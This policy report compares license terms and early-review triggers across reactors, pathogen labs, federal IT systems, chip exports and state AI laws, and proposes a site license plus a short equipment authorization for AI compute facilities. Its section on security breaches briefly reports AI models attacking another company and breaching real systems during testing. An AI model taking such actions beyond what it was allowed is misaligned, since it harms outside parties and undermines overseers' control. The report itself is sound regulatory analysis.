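Reviews are slow in both countries. The IAEA recommends finishing each one within three years. In France, the regulator accepted the objectives for the fourth review of its twenty 1,300-megawatt reactors in 2019, and ASNR set the common conditions for running them beyond forty years in July 2025. The first of the resulting modifications was due in early 2026, at the Paluel plant. Between the 2019 and 2025 decisions, Nvidia released the A100, the H100 and the GB200.

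The French reviews lead to improvements because an operator must bring an old reactor closer to the safety level of the newest ones, whereas a US owner seeking renewal need only keep to its current licensing basis. EDF, which runs the French reactors, must also report every year on whether it has the industrial capacity to finish the work on time. French law is stricter with older reactors, and *Motifs de la décision*, a government note on a draft decree, mentions special provisions for reviews after a reactor's 35th year.

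British operators have more control over their review intervals. *LC 15*, ONR's guide to the license condition on periodic review, says that the regulator can order a review at any interval but rarely does. Most reviews follow the operator's own arrangements, which normally set a ten-year interval.

It is much harder to show that periodic reviews prevent accidents, because serious accidents are rare with or without them. The IAEA accepts that a country can achieve the same result as periodic reviews by dealing with problems thoroughly enough as they arise. The United States relies on that approach and requires no periodic safety review.

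### Research reactors that no longer need renewal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses small reactors for research, most of them on university campuses. Licenses for facilities used for research or medical therapy no longer expire under the NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), a rule that took effect in January 2025.

Two kinds of small facility still have a license term. Commercial facilities, such as plants that make medical isotopes, have one because the forty-year limit in section 103 also applies to them. The other kind is the "testing facility", where the worst plausible accident could expose someone off site to more than 1 rem of radiation, about the level at which US guidance starts to recommend sheltering or evacuation. The only testing facility now operating belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

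The NRC used to define a testing facility mainly by whether its thermal power exceeded 10 megawatts. NIST called that number arbitrary, and the NRC agreed that power alone does not reflect the safety features between the fuel and the public. An AI regulator might also prefer to sort facilities by the harm they could do, but it would first need an accepted way to calculate the worst accident at a data center, and none exists.

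Instead of renewing its license, every small facility must send the NRC an updated safety analysis report at least every five years. Inspectors visit the larger reactors every year and aim to inspect those below 2 megawatts every two years. The NRC can still modify, suspend or revoke a license if a report or an inspection reveals a problem.

The NRC gave three reasons why these reactors could do without a term:

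- They pose little risk. Of the 30 facilities eligible for the change, 26 keep their fuel in a tank or pool that holds enough water to cool it without pumps.
- They have few problems with aging, and those tend to be obvious. When instruments fail, for example, the reactor shuts down automatically.
- They change slowly. All the facilities together ask for about five license amendments a year, and each one makes about five other changes a year that call for a formal safety evaluation but not the NRC's approval.

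A data center would pass the aging test, since the operator replaces chips that stop working, but it would fail the test of slow change. Whether it poses little risk depends on what the models trained there can do, which the licensing review is supposed to determine.

The old system of fixed terms had worked badly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC suspended renewals of these licenses for several years, then granted many in a short time, relying largely on generic evaluations. Those twenty-year renewals began to expire in the late 1990s, as did some of the original forty-year licenses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency again put off much of the renewal work. Reactors legally ran for years past their licenses' expiry dates because their owners had applied for renewal on time.

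The NRC also found that some safety reports did not match the plant's current licensing basis. Owners had to submit a report only when they applied for renewal, which could be twenty years or more after the last one. Some university reactors had a single part-time employee, and by the time they applied, nobody remembered the reasoning behind the old report. NRC inspectors had been visiting throughout, so a long gap between reports can leave a regulator with poor records even on a site it inspects regularly.

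Only a facility that has already passed a full renewal under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1996 guidance gets a license without an end date. The others must go through one more renewal first. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses and Establishing Initial Final Safety Analysis Report Update* (2025) set the due dates for the first updated reports from the facilities that qualified. None could be due before January 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether reporting every five years works. The NRC estimates that the rule will save it $12 million over twenty years and the facilities $5.5 million. Local residents lose the chance to challenge a license at renewal, but they can still comment on amendments and petition the agency.

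The NRC has not extended this arrangement to small commercial reactors. In its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), it considered building on the research reactor rule, since many of the designs are similar, but proposed separate regulations. The contents list in the Federal Register (2026) includes sections on applying for renewal and how long a renewal lasts. Microreactors would hold commercial licenses, so their licenses would need an end date however safe the reactors were.

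### Laboratories that hold dangerous germs

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, regulates US laboratories that keep pathogens and toxins such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory must register with the program to hold these agents, so the registration works as a license. It lasts for at most three years under the program's rules (42 CFR Part 73 for human pathogens).

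A laboratory's agents, staff and experiments change over time, and its registration lists all of them. The laboratory must apply for an amendment before any of this information changes, such as when it wants to add a pathogen, use a new room, change its work with an agent it already has, or replace the official responsible for compliance. Everyone with access to the agents must pass an FBI check, and that approval also lasts at most three years. The laboratory must inspect its registered rooms and review its security and safety plans every year.

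Some experiments, such as deliberately making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval even if the laboratory is registered for that pathogen. The listed agent is the same, but the work could make it much more dangerous. A data center raises a similar difficulty when a developer uses a better algorithm on chips that the regulator has already counted.

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, shows the limits of this system. For more than a decade its staff shipped anthrax samples to other laboratories, believing that radiation had killed the spores. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that some were alive, and investigators traced shipments to well over a hundred laboratories. Dugway was registered to hold anthrax throughout, and several three-year renewals passed without anyone catching the problem. Because the staff thought their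 method worked, they had nothing to report in an amendment.

### Federal computer systems

A US government agency may not run a computer system until a senior official has accepted its security risks in a written "authorization to operate". For many years, a White House budget office policy, Circular A-130, required agencies to repeat the authorization at least every three years and after any significant change. In 2011 the office told them to stop relying on the three-year cycle and move to "ongoing authorization", in which the official keeps reviewing the decision as monitoring data comes in.

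The three-year review cycle produced thick files that described a computer system on the day it was assessed. Staff install software updates every week and researchers publish new weaknesses every day, so each file was soon out of date. A system can become less secure even if its owner changes nothing, because an attacker can find an existing flaw.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework* (Special Publication 800-37, revised in 2018) lets an agency drop the expiration date from a system's authorization on two conditions. The system must already have passed a complete initial review, with no credit for earlier ones, and the agency must have a working program to monitor the system's security controls, which are safeguards such as password rules, backups and locked doors. The program has to cover every control, check each one as often as the agency's written strategy requires, and be rigorous enough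 for the official who authorizes the system to rely on the results.

Much of this is automatic. Software keeps an inventory of the machines on the network, compares their settings with approved ones, and scans for known weaknesses. People check the controls that software cannot, such as staff training or the locks on a server room. They rotate through these controls, checking the most important or changeable ones more often.

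NIST's framework replaces the expiry date with reviews at a set frequency, in which the official looks at the results and decides again whether to accept the risk. Certain events trigger an earlier decision, including a new threat, a rise in the number of defects, a new authorizing official, or a significant change to the system. NIST gives a new or upgraded hardware platform as an example of a change that may be significant.

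The evidence against the old three-year cycle includes an audit of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. In November 2014, its inspector general reported that 21 of the agency's systems had been due for a new authorization that year and that 11 were running without a valid one. The following spring, the agency's chief information officer extended all the expired authorizations at once. In 2015 the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The missed deadlines may not have caused the theft, but they show that an expiry date has little effect if an agency depends on a system too much to switch it off.

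Continuous monitoring has failed as well. In 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in routine updates to SolarWinds network software. The intruders had been inside nine federal agencies for months, and the agencies' monitoring had not detected them because the update came from a trusted supplier and looked normal. Monitoring can find the changes it is set up to detect. At a compute facility, those would probably include new chips and more power but not a new training method.

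### Export licenses for AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced AI chips. Under section 750.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, a license is generally valid for four years, which is close to how long many operators keep a generation of accelerators in use. Each license covers specific goods for specific recipients, and the bureau can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice.

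When an export license expires, the exporter must stop shipping chips, but the buyer can keep using those that have already arrived. A buyer who wants the next generation needs a new license, so the bureau normally makes a new decision at each refresh, but not when the buyer does more with the chips it already has.

In September 2024 the bureau extended its "validated end-user" program to data centers abroad. The program already let approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate license for each sale. To qualify, a data center had to give details of its customers and its physical and computer security, allow US officials to visit, and report regularly on the chips it received. The authorization had no fixed end date, but the bureau could change or revoke it.

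A January 2025 rule would have split the program in two and given some companies a ceiling on computing power that rose in steps, to the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. It is the only case here in which a government set a timetable for how much computing a company could install. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Microsoft's shipments to the United Arab Emirates later that year used ordinary licenses. It is unclear whether any data center holds the special authorization in 2026. The November 2026 export rule on remote access to large data centers relies on licenses.

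The program has a longer record with chip factories. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies, used it to bring American equipment into their factories in China. In August 2025 the bureau announced that it would end those authorizations in 120 days. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. The companies, which had relied on a permission with no end date, then received one-year approvals for 2026, shorter than an ordinary export license.

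The bureau's distinction between keeping a factory running and upgrading it is hard to apply to a data center. An operator who replaces a broken accelerator with the same model is maintaining the site. But after a few years the old model may be out of production, and the replacement will be faster, so the repair is also an upgrade.

### How the systems compare

| System | What changes over time | Clock | Evidence |
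|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | Long-lived parts age | License of up to 40 years, renewals of up to 20 | Good record to year 60, none beyond |
| British and French nuclear sites | Parts, standards, staff and surroundings | No end date; review every ten years | French reviews bring upgrades but take years |
| US research reactors | Very little | No end date for most; updated report at least every five years | Old renewals fell far behind; too early to judge the new system |
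| Laboratories with dangerous germs | Agents, people and experiments | Registration of up to three years; amendment before any change | Years of live anthrax shipments went unnoticed |
| Federal computer systems | Software, equipment and known weaknesses | Three years, or a set frequency under continuous monitoring | Missed deadlines under the old system; SolarWinds under the new |
| Export licenses for chips | Chips, buyers and foreign policy | Generally four years, for shipping only | Fresh decision on new chips, none on later use |
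| Validated end-user authorization | Equipment and capacity inside an approved site | No end date; revocable | Little or no use by data centers; chip factories lost theirs at 120 days' notice |

Federal computer systems are the closest comparison to AI data centers. Their hardware and software change quickly while the building and the agency stay the same, and discoveries made elsewhere can raise their risk. But the official who authorizes a federal system usually works for the agency that runs it and can see the monitoring data directly. The operator of a private data center would have to give this data to an outside regulator, and might contest each item.

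Laboratories have part of the same problem as data centers, because new and more dangerous contents can arrive in an unchanged building. Unlike data centers, they deal with a fairly stable list of dangerous germs, which a regulator can name in advance. Chip factories are also similar to data centers, since new equipment can raise a factory's output without a new building, which is why the bureau would not license upgrades.

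Reactors in any country mostly don't face the rapid change that chip replacement brings to data centers. A reactor's power stays within its licensed limit until the regulator agrees to raise it, so an interval of ten or twenty years only has to account for aging, new knowledge and changes in management. A data center's buildings, security and management also change slowly, so a ten-year review suits them better than it suits the chips.

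## How long should a license for a compute facility last?

A single term suits a compute facility badly, because its building and power contracts last for decades and its chips for a few years. The best fit is probably a license of about twenty years for the site, joined to an authorization of about three years for the equipment installed there. Nobody has tried this for data centers, so the case for it rests on a comparison of five designs:

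- a forty-year term, copied from reactors;
- a term of three to five years, matched to the refresh cycle;
- a yearly license;
- a license with no end date, under which the operator must keep reporting and accept inspections;
- a long site license joined to a short authorization for the installed equipment.

Four criteria help in comparing possible license terms. The regulator should find out soon when the risk changes, and lenders and power suppliers need enough certainty to sign long contracts. The regulator also has to be able to do the work, and its review has to remain a real decision rather than a formality.

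### How long lenders and power suppliers commit

By March 2026, the largest cloud companies had promised more than $700 billion for future data center leases, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). Leases of very large sites typically last at least ten years, Bisnow reports. Alphabet's leases that had not yet begun in late 2025 ranged from one to 25 years, according to Fortune (2026). Such leases average 16 years in one landlord's 2025 accounts, *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies*.

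Power contracts last about as long. In 2025, Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois for twenty years. Ohio's utility regulator ordered new large data centers on one company's network to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, for up to twelve years. Loans secured by chips have much shorter terms.

| Commitment | Typical length or example |
|---|---|
| Loan secured on accelerators | About 5 years |
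| Lease of a very large site | 10 years or more |
| Utility supply contract | 12 to 15 years |
| Purchase of a nuclear plant's output | 20 years |
| Bonds that financed Meta's Hyperion campus | About 24 years, to 2049 |

Investors can accept a short commitment if someone compensates them for it, as happened with the Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta sold most of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and will lease the campus back for four years at a time, with options to extend. In return, Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and certain conditions are met, it must make a capped payment based on what the campus is then worth.

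A data center would be harder to finance if its license could lapse every four years. Meta controls whether it renews its lease, but it would not control whether a regulator renewed its license. Someone would have to insure investors against a refusal, and if the government did, every refusal would cost public money. The operator could provide that insurance, but it would then have even more reason to fight a refusal.

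Short leases can also hide how much a company stands to lose. Moody's Ratings' *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) examines how the reported figures account for renewal options and value guarantees. A regulator who read only the lease length might conclude that Meta could leave Hyperion cheaply after four years.

A simple calculation shows why lenders would care about the number of renewals. If a regulator refuses a fraction p of renewals, and n renewals fall due before a loan ends, then:

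chance that the license outlasts the loan = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose the loan lasts twenty years and the regulator refuses 2 percent of renewals. (The refusal rate is invented.)

| License term | Renewals during the loan | Chance of a refusal before the loan ends |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0 | 0% |
| 5 years | 3 | 6% |
| 3 years | 6 | 11% |
| 1 year | 19 | 32% |

The calculation exaggerates the risk of losing a yearly license, because a regulator who approved a site last year has less reason to refuse it this year. Lenders would also worry less if refusals depended on published rules that a careful operator could follow. Even so, few would make a twenty-year loan to a site with a one-in-three, or even a one-in-ten, chance of losing its license.

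Many of the people exposed to a refusal would be investors outside the cloud companies and their banks, with no say in how the operator runs the site. In 2025, issuers sold $27 billion of securities backed by data centers, mostly very large ones, according to *Data Center Leases*, a report by the credit rating agency KBRA.

### How many reviews a year

The regulator's yearly workload depends on the number of facilities and the term:

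reviews per year = facilities / term in years

Nobody has published a complete count of very large AI facilities. Epoch AI's public tracker of the biggest sites began in November 2025 with 13, all in the United States, and has since grown. Earlier that year, Epoch AI's researchers published a broader dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers worldwide, many of them small by current standards. A regulator could therefore have to license a few dozen facilities or several hundred, depending on where it set the threshold for requiring a license.

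With 40 facilities, a five-year term would mean 8 reviews a year and a one-year term would mean 40. If each review took 10,000 hours of staff time (a guess), or about six people for a year, the agency would need roughly 50 reviewers for the five-year term and 240 for the one-year term. The NRC granted second renewals to 16 reactors in the eighteen months to June 2026, about 11 a year, and reactors at the same plant often share a review. The NRC had experienced staff and a catalog of methods it had already accepted, which a new AI regulator would lack.

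The workload would also grow without any new construction. If the threshold were a fixed amount of compute capacity, and chips kept delivering 40 percent more computing per watt each year, a site at half the threshold would cross it in about two years by replacing its chips. Congress could raise the threshold over time to limit the number of facilities that need a license, but some facilities would then become more powerful without review.

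Giving the first licenses different lengths, from three years to seven, would spread out the work of renewing them. If the agency issued all 40 in the same year with five-year terms, all 40 would come up for renewal in the fifth year. The NRC had this problem with research reactors, whose renewals came due in waves.

### When a short license outlasts its term

A short term is less effective if the old license stays valid while a renewal application is pending, as it does under the Administrative Procedure Act for anyone who files on time. If an operator files six months before its license expires and the review takes eighteen months, the license lasts a year longer than its term. The extra year lengthens a five-year license by a fifth but doubles a one-year license.

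A backlog makes this much worse. If the agency can finish only 10 reviews a year and has 40 facilities, it will review each one about every four years, whatever license term Congress sets. A one-year license would then add paperwork without making reviews more frequent than under a four-year license. Once the term is down to four years, hiring more reviewers would do more for safety than shortening it further.

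Congress could let an operator keep running its existing chips, but not add capacity, if its license expires before the agency has decided whether to renew it. This would be better than letting the license lapse. A lapse would shut down operators that had done nothing wrong because the agency was slow, and officials would probably approve weak applications to avoid that. If the operator could keep running but not expand, it would have a good reason to file early and answer questions quickly, and reviewers would be under less pressure to approve.

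A license of three to five years would rarely expire just as the operator replaced its chips, because operators replace them a few halls at a time. On a campus that refits one of its five halls each year, a newly refitted hall would run for about two years on average before the next five-yearly review. Since no date would match the replacement of all the chips, the regulator might as well choose a fixed calendar date.

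### Intervals in state AI laws

Three US states already have laws on advanced AI that set review intervals. These laws apply to developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the duties below apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| State | What the developer must do | How often | Starting |
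|---|---|---|---|
| California | Review its safety framework | At least yearly | January 2026 |
| New York | Review its safety framework | At least yearly | January 2027 |
| New York | Renew its registration | Every two years | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Renew its registration | Yearly | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Hire an independent auditor | Yearly | January 2028 |
| All three | Summarize catastrophic risks from its own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in New York and Illinois |

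New York's registration looks most like a license. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the section requiring it sets no safety standard. A developer must renew the statement early if the model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially.

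Late filing costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. Other violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The state's registration portal is open, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers and reports that the state may also take enforcement action against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson would not explain how.

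Illinois alone requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and met the act's other reporting duties, and it assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the state receives a redacted copy of the report.

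California has no registration or audit requirement. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. A company could therefore comply for years by reviewing its framework annually and deciding each time that it needed no changes.

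All of these duties fall on the developer, not the facility. A company that owned a very large data center and rented all of it to others would have no duties under the three laws unless it also trained frontier models. The nearest thing to an interval for facilities is the yearly environmental report that H.R. 9183, the House bill, would require from large AI data centers. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill authorizes no extra money for the work.

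These laws are better evidence for frequent reporting than for frequent licensing. Legislators were willing to ask for documents every year or every quarter because the state does not have to approve them. The laws are also too new to show whether yearly reviews stay serious after the first few rounds. But a compute license could include a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, which checks a company without requiring the regulator to make a decision each year.

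### How the five designs compare

The table applies the four tests to 40 facilities. It assumes a twenty-year site license and a three-year equipment authorization for the fifth design.

| Design | How soon it catches a change in risk | Certainty for lenders and power suppliers | Decisions for the regulator | Danger of becoming a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty-year term | Up to 40 years | High on paper | 1 a year | Low, because renewals almost never happen |
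| Three to five years | Up to 5 years | Covers chip loans, but not leases or power contracts | 8 to 13 a year | Moderate |
| Yearly license | Up to 1 year, if reviews finish on time | Very low | 40 a year | High |
| No end date, continuing duties | Quickly, if monitoring detects it | High until the regulator revokes it | No renewals, but constant monitoring | High, because nothing forces a decision |
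| Site license and equipment authorization | Up to 3 years for equipment, 20 for the site | High for the site, moderate for the chips | 2 site reviews and 13 equipment reviews a year | Moderate |

A license with no end date works best when the regulator can see what is happening inside the facility. Federal agencies may drop the expiration date for their own computer systems only after they have a working monitoring program. A new AI regulator would start without one and have to judge new training methods as well as count chips. Lenders might like a license with no end date, but they would remember that the Commerce Department ended the open-ended authorizations for Korean chip factories in China with 120 days' notice.

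The fifth design suits the way companies already finance data centers. Often one company owns the building and leases it to another that owns the chips. The landlord could hold the site license, covering the building, its physical security and its power supply. The tenant would hold the equipment authorization, capping compute capacity. If the regulator refused to renew the tenant's authorization, the landlord could look for another tenant, much as Blue Owl's funds would if Meta left Hyperion.

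This protection is limited because few companies could fill a two-gigawatt campus, and most of them might be under the same regulator's scrutiny. The separation also doesn't protect a company that owns both the building and the chips, since it would earn no rent from an empty hall. If the regulator's concern was growth, it could reduce the loss by refusing only additional capacity and letting the existing chips keep running. It would still need the power to stop all the chips if the operator were unsafe at any size.

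The fifth design need not take the regulator much more work than a five-year license for everything. If an equipment review took half as much work as a full one, 13 equipment reviews and two site reviews a year would need about 50 reviewers, roughly the same as the 8 full reviews a year under a five-year license. The regulator would also look at the chips every three years instead of every five. But the workload would stay this low only if the regulator kept equipment reviews narrow, and reviewers would be tempted to reopen questions about the site each time.

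### The argument for long terms

The best reason to prefer a long term is that a regulator can respond to changes without waiting for a license to expire. The NRC used this argument for its proposed forty-year manufacturing licenses. A compute license could cap a facility's capacity, so that the operator would need approval before installing much more powerful chips. With that cap in place, a short term would mostly make borrowing more expensive, especially for smaller companies that could not offer a guarantee like Meta's.

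The ceiling would catch a new generation of chips but not better algorithms. If better algorithms made a site riskier, the regulator would have to justify intervening against a company with an unexpired license and billions of dollars at stake.

A long term also offers investors little protection from voters. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. A federal license would not necessarily protect a site from local limits on land or water use. Investors may be safer with a license that a publicly trusted regulator reviews every few years than with a long one that the next legislature wants to overturn.

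### The argument for short terms

The argument for a short term starts from uncertainty about the next few years. With new chips and the central estimate of algorithmic progress, a site on the same power supply could do about 540 times as much AI work after five years, so a regulator's first-year assessment of its risks would be nearly useless by the fifth. A one-year term would limit the damage from a bad decision and let the agency improve its rules as it learned.

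Frequent renewals can miss a problem that nobody is looking for. Dugway Proving Ground passed several three-year renewals while it was shipping live anthrax. The threat of refusal also becomes less believable as reviews become more frequent. An official who approved a facility twelve months ago would have to explain what had changed, and refusing might shut down a site that hospitals or banks depend on.

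The Korean chip factories are the closest thing to evidence that businesses can operate with yearly permission, since they kept running on one-year approvals in 2026. But their owners had already built them and accepted these terms because the alternative was worse, so their case is weak evidence of whether anyone would build a new facility on the same terms.

This objection applies more strongly to a yearly license than to a three-year one. A three-year license gives the agency time to finish a review, which might take six months, and gives the operator time to act on the findings before the next review.

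### Why about twenty years and about three

A 20-year site license would last about as long as the longer leases and power contracts. It would not cover the full term of the Hyperion bonds, but bondholders would face only one site renewal. A building and its security arrangements change slowly, so a review halfway through the license, as in Britain and France, would catch most problems.

The three-year figure for equipment is harder to defend. On the central estimate, better algorithms alone would let the same chips do about 16 times as much after three years, compared with 6 times after two. Five years seems too long. Two years would be safer than three, but it would raise equipment reviews from 13 a year to 20, and an agency that could complete only 13 would still review each facility only every three years. A new regulator could reasonably start with three years and a yearly independent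 audit, then shorten the term once it could finish its reviews on time.

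## What changes should trigger a review before the license expires?

A regulator should probably require an early review when a facility's compute capacity is about to pass three times the approved level, when another company takes control of the facility, or after a serious security failure. New chips and faster network connections justify a notice to the regulator but not a full review. A more capable model matters more than any of these changes, but its capability is the hardest for outsiders to measure, and the model may have come from another site.

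### How reactor owners get permission to raise power

A reactor's license sets its maximum power, and the owner needs a license amendment for any increase, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a power uprate. The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* describes three classes, which differ in size and in how much of the plant the owner has to change.

| Class | Size | What the owner changes | Increase on a 3,000 MW reactor | Safety review |
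|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | Instruments that measure feedwater flow | Under 60 MW | 6 months |
| Stretch | Typically up to 7% | Instrument settings, but no major equipment | Up to 210 MW | 9 months |
| Extended | Above that, with approvals up to 20% | Turbines, pumps, generators or transformers | Up to 600 MW | 12 months |

The review times are the NRC's targets for its safety evaluation, counted from the day it accepts the application. The National Law Review reports that, under the hearing rule of November 2026, contested cases over the two smaller classes of increase should finish in less than six months, while most other license amendments should take about 11 to 13.5 months.

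An owner can raise a reactor's power by installing a more precise flow meter. Engineers calculate the power partly from the flow of feedwater, and they leave room in the safety analysis for measurement error. A more precise meter reduces that error, so the owner can use part of the room.

Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows a reactor owner to make smaller changes without a license amendment if they would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident and meet several similar tests.

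The review for a reactor power increase, called an uprate, fits a compute facility better than the renewal review does. Owners and inspectors can both measure power, the owner needs approval before exceeding the power limit, and a larger increase gets a longer review.

### Installed capacity

Compute capacity is the closest equivalent to a reactor's power. Suppose a regulator approves a facility at one level and requires a review before it reaches k times that level. If capacity grows by a fraction g each year, the time until the review is:

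years until review = ln k / ln(1 + g)

| Review at | g = 13% | g = 40% | g = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the approved level | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 3 times | 9.0 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 4 times | 11.3 years | 4.1 years | 2 years |

The 40 percent column uses Epoch AI's trend for a site on fixed power, and the 13 percent column uses the slower growth of Nvidia's chips in the FP16 number format. A site that is also adding power could easily double its computing capacity every year.

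A 20 percent increase over the approved level, the size of the largest reactor uprate, would be too small a trigger. A facility growing 40 percent a year would pass that threshold in about six and a half months, but the NRC allows a year to review an increase of that size, so the operator would need its next approval before it had received the last one.

Under the formula, capacity doubles sooner than most operators replace their chips, and it quadruples in about the length of a four-year refresh cycle. But the formula assumes steady growth, as on a large campus where the operator refits one hall at a time. If an operator refits its only hall all at once, capacity stays flat for years and then jumps. After four years on the 40 percent trend, it would jump to 3.8 times the approved level, just short of a fourfold trigger, so the hall could receive entirely new chips without a review. The first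 review would come in year eight, when the operator was preparing to go to almost 15 times the approved level.

The choice of trigger also depends on the license term. With a three-year equipment authorization, a site on the 40 percent trend reaches 2.7 times its approved level by renewal. A doubling trigger would bring almost every operator back a year early, making the authorization effectively a two-year one. A threefold trigger is the better choice because it would leave ordinary upgrades to the scheduled renewal and catch sites that grow faster than about 44 percent a year. The regulator would have to change the threshold if the trend changed.

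Outsiders can measure installed capacity fairly well. Few companies make advanced accelerators, so a regulator could compare the makers' sales records with what operators declare and send inspectors to count the chips. Capacity is only a rough measure of risk, since better algorithms let the same chips do more, but a much larger facility can usually train a more powerful model.

Operators could get around a badly worded trigger by growing in small steps. If a license required a review only for a single expansion above 25 percent, four expansions of 20 percent would double the site's capacity without triggering a review. The NRC's process for smaller changes has a similar weakness, because owners compare each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones. A compute regulator could avoid this by comparing the site's total capacity with the last level it approved.

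Splitting chips between sites is harder to prevent. A company could keep two facilities just below the trigger and use both for the same model. The November export rule adds up the chips at linked sites, and a license could do the same for all the sites a company controls. But the company would then have a reason to put the second site under another owner or in another country.

### Faster links between machines or sites

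Accelerators training one model must keep exchanging updates to it, so a fast link can let two sites work as one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored in two bytes each. One full exchange is then 16 trillion bits. If each site computes for 20 seconds between exchanges, a link of 400 gigabits per second adds 40 seconds to every step and makes training three times slower. A link of 10 terabits per second adds only 1.6 seconds. (These numbers are invented, and real systems overlap computing with communication.)

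This suggests a trigger based on link speed, but better algorithms could soon undermine it. DiLoCo, a training method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, let groups of machines communicate 500 times less, though on much smaller models. If the two sites exchanged updates only every 500 steps, the slow link would add less than 1 percent to the training time.

Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company is using several sites together. They can see it dig a trench for new cable, but they can't see it lease fiber that is already in the ground. Even if they knew the speed of a link, they couldn't tell whether it carried training updates or customers' files. The regulator could require operators to report large new links between sites and then count the linked sites together for the capacity trigger.

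### A new generation of accelerators

A switch to a new generation of chips would be an easy trigger to verify, because the model number appears on the hardware and the invoices, but it is a poor guide to risk. On a fixed power supply, moving from GB200s to Vera Rubin chips can raise or lower a site's computing capacity, depending on the number format. An operator with spare power could also triple its capacity without setting off this trigger by buying more of the chips it already had. A regulator would also have to define a generation for companies such as Google and Amazon, which design their own chips.

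Manufacturers can design products to avoid a hardware rule. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that kept most of their computing speed but had slower links between chips, which put them outside the limits. Companies would probably try to avoid a license review in the same way if they could.

### A new operator or major customer

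A facility can become more dangerous if a careless company takes it over, even if its equipment stays the same. Under NRC rules, an owner needs the agency's written consent to transfer a reactor license, including indirectly, such as when another company buys the owner. The NRC aims to finish its safety evaluation of an operating reactor's license transfer within eight months.

A compute regulator could adopt this rule almost unchanged. Changes of ownership usually leave a public record, although a buyer can use shell companies to hide its identity or acquire control gradually.

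Customers are harder to track because only the operator knows who is renting the machines, and sometimes even the operator doesn't. A license could require a review before any customer takes more than, say, a quarter of a facility's capacity. A customer could try to avoid the review by dividing its order among subsidiaries or renting through a reseller, so the operator would have to find out who ultimately used the chips, as Microsoft proposed in 2023.

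An eight-month review may be tolerable for a customer signing a five-year contract, but a company that needs chips for three months would go elsewhere. The trigger should therefore apply only to the few customers large enough to train a frontier model there.

### A security breach

A breach is direct evidence that a facility's protections have failed, so it may indicate risk better than any hardware measure. But the operator usually learns of a breach before the regulator does and has reasons to keep quiet. The operator may also miss it, as federal agencies did with SolarWinds. AI companies have also missed breaches by their own models. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked another company, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging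 Face* (2026).

Operators could also avoid the trigger by looking less carefully for breaches or by classifying a serious breach as a minor one. An automatic full review after every reported breach would make this worse, because it would punish the operators with the best detection. The NRC is generally more lenient about minor violations that owners find and fix themselves, and a compute regulator could do the same.

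A facility license would work better if reporting an incident did not automatically trigger a review. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, gives developers five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the theft of its weights. A facility license could set a similar deadline and let the regulator decide, once it had the facts, whether to reopen the license. Theft of model weights would almost always justify reopening it, but theft of a laptop with nothing important on it would not.

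### A more capable model

Model capability is the best guide to risk, and it is the only one of the six changes that reflects better algorithms as well as better hardware. Existing AI rules and company policies therefore focus on models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements shared by twelve developers' policies. At these thresholds, a model could pose severe risks and would need new safeguards.

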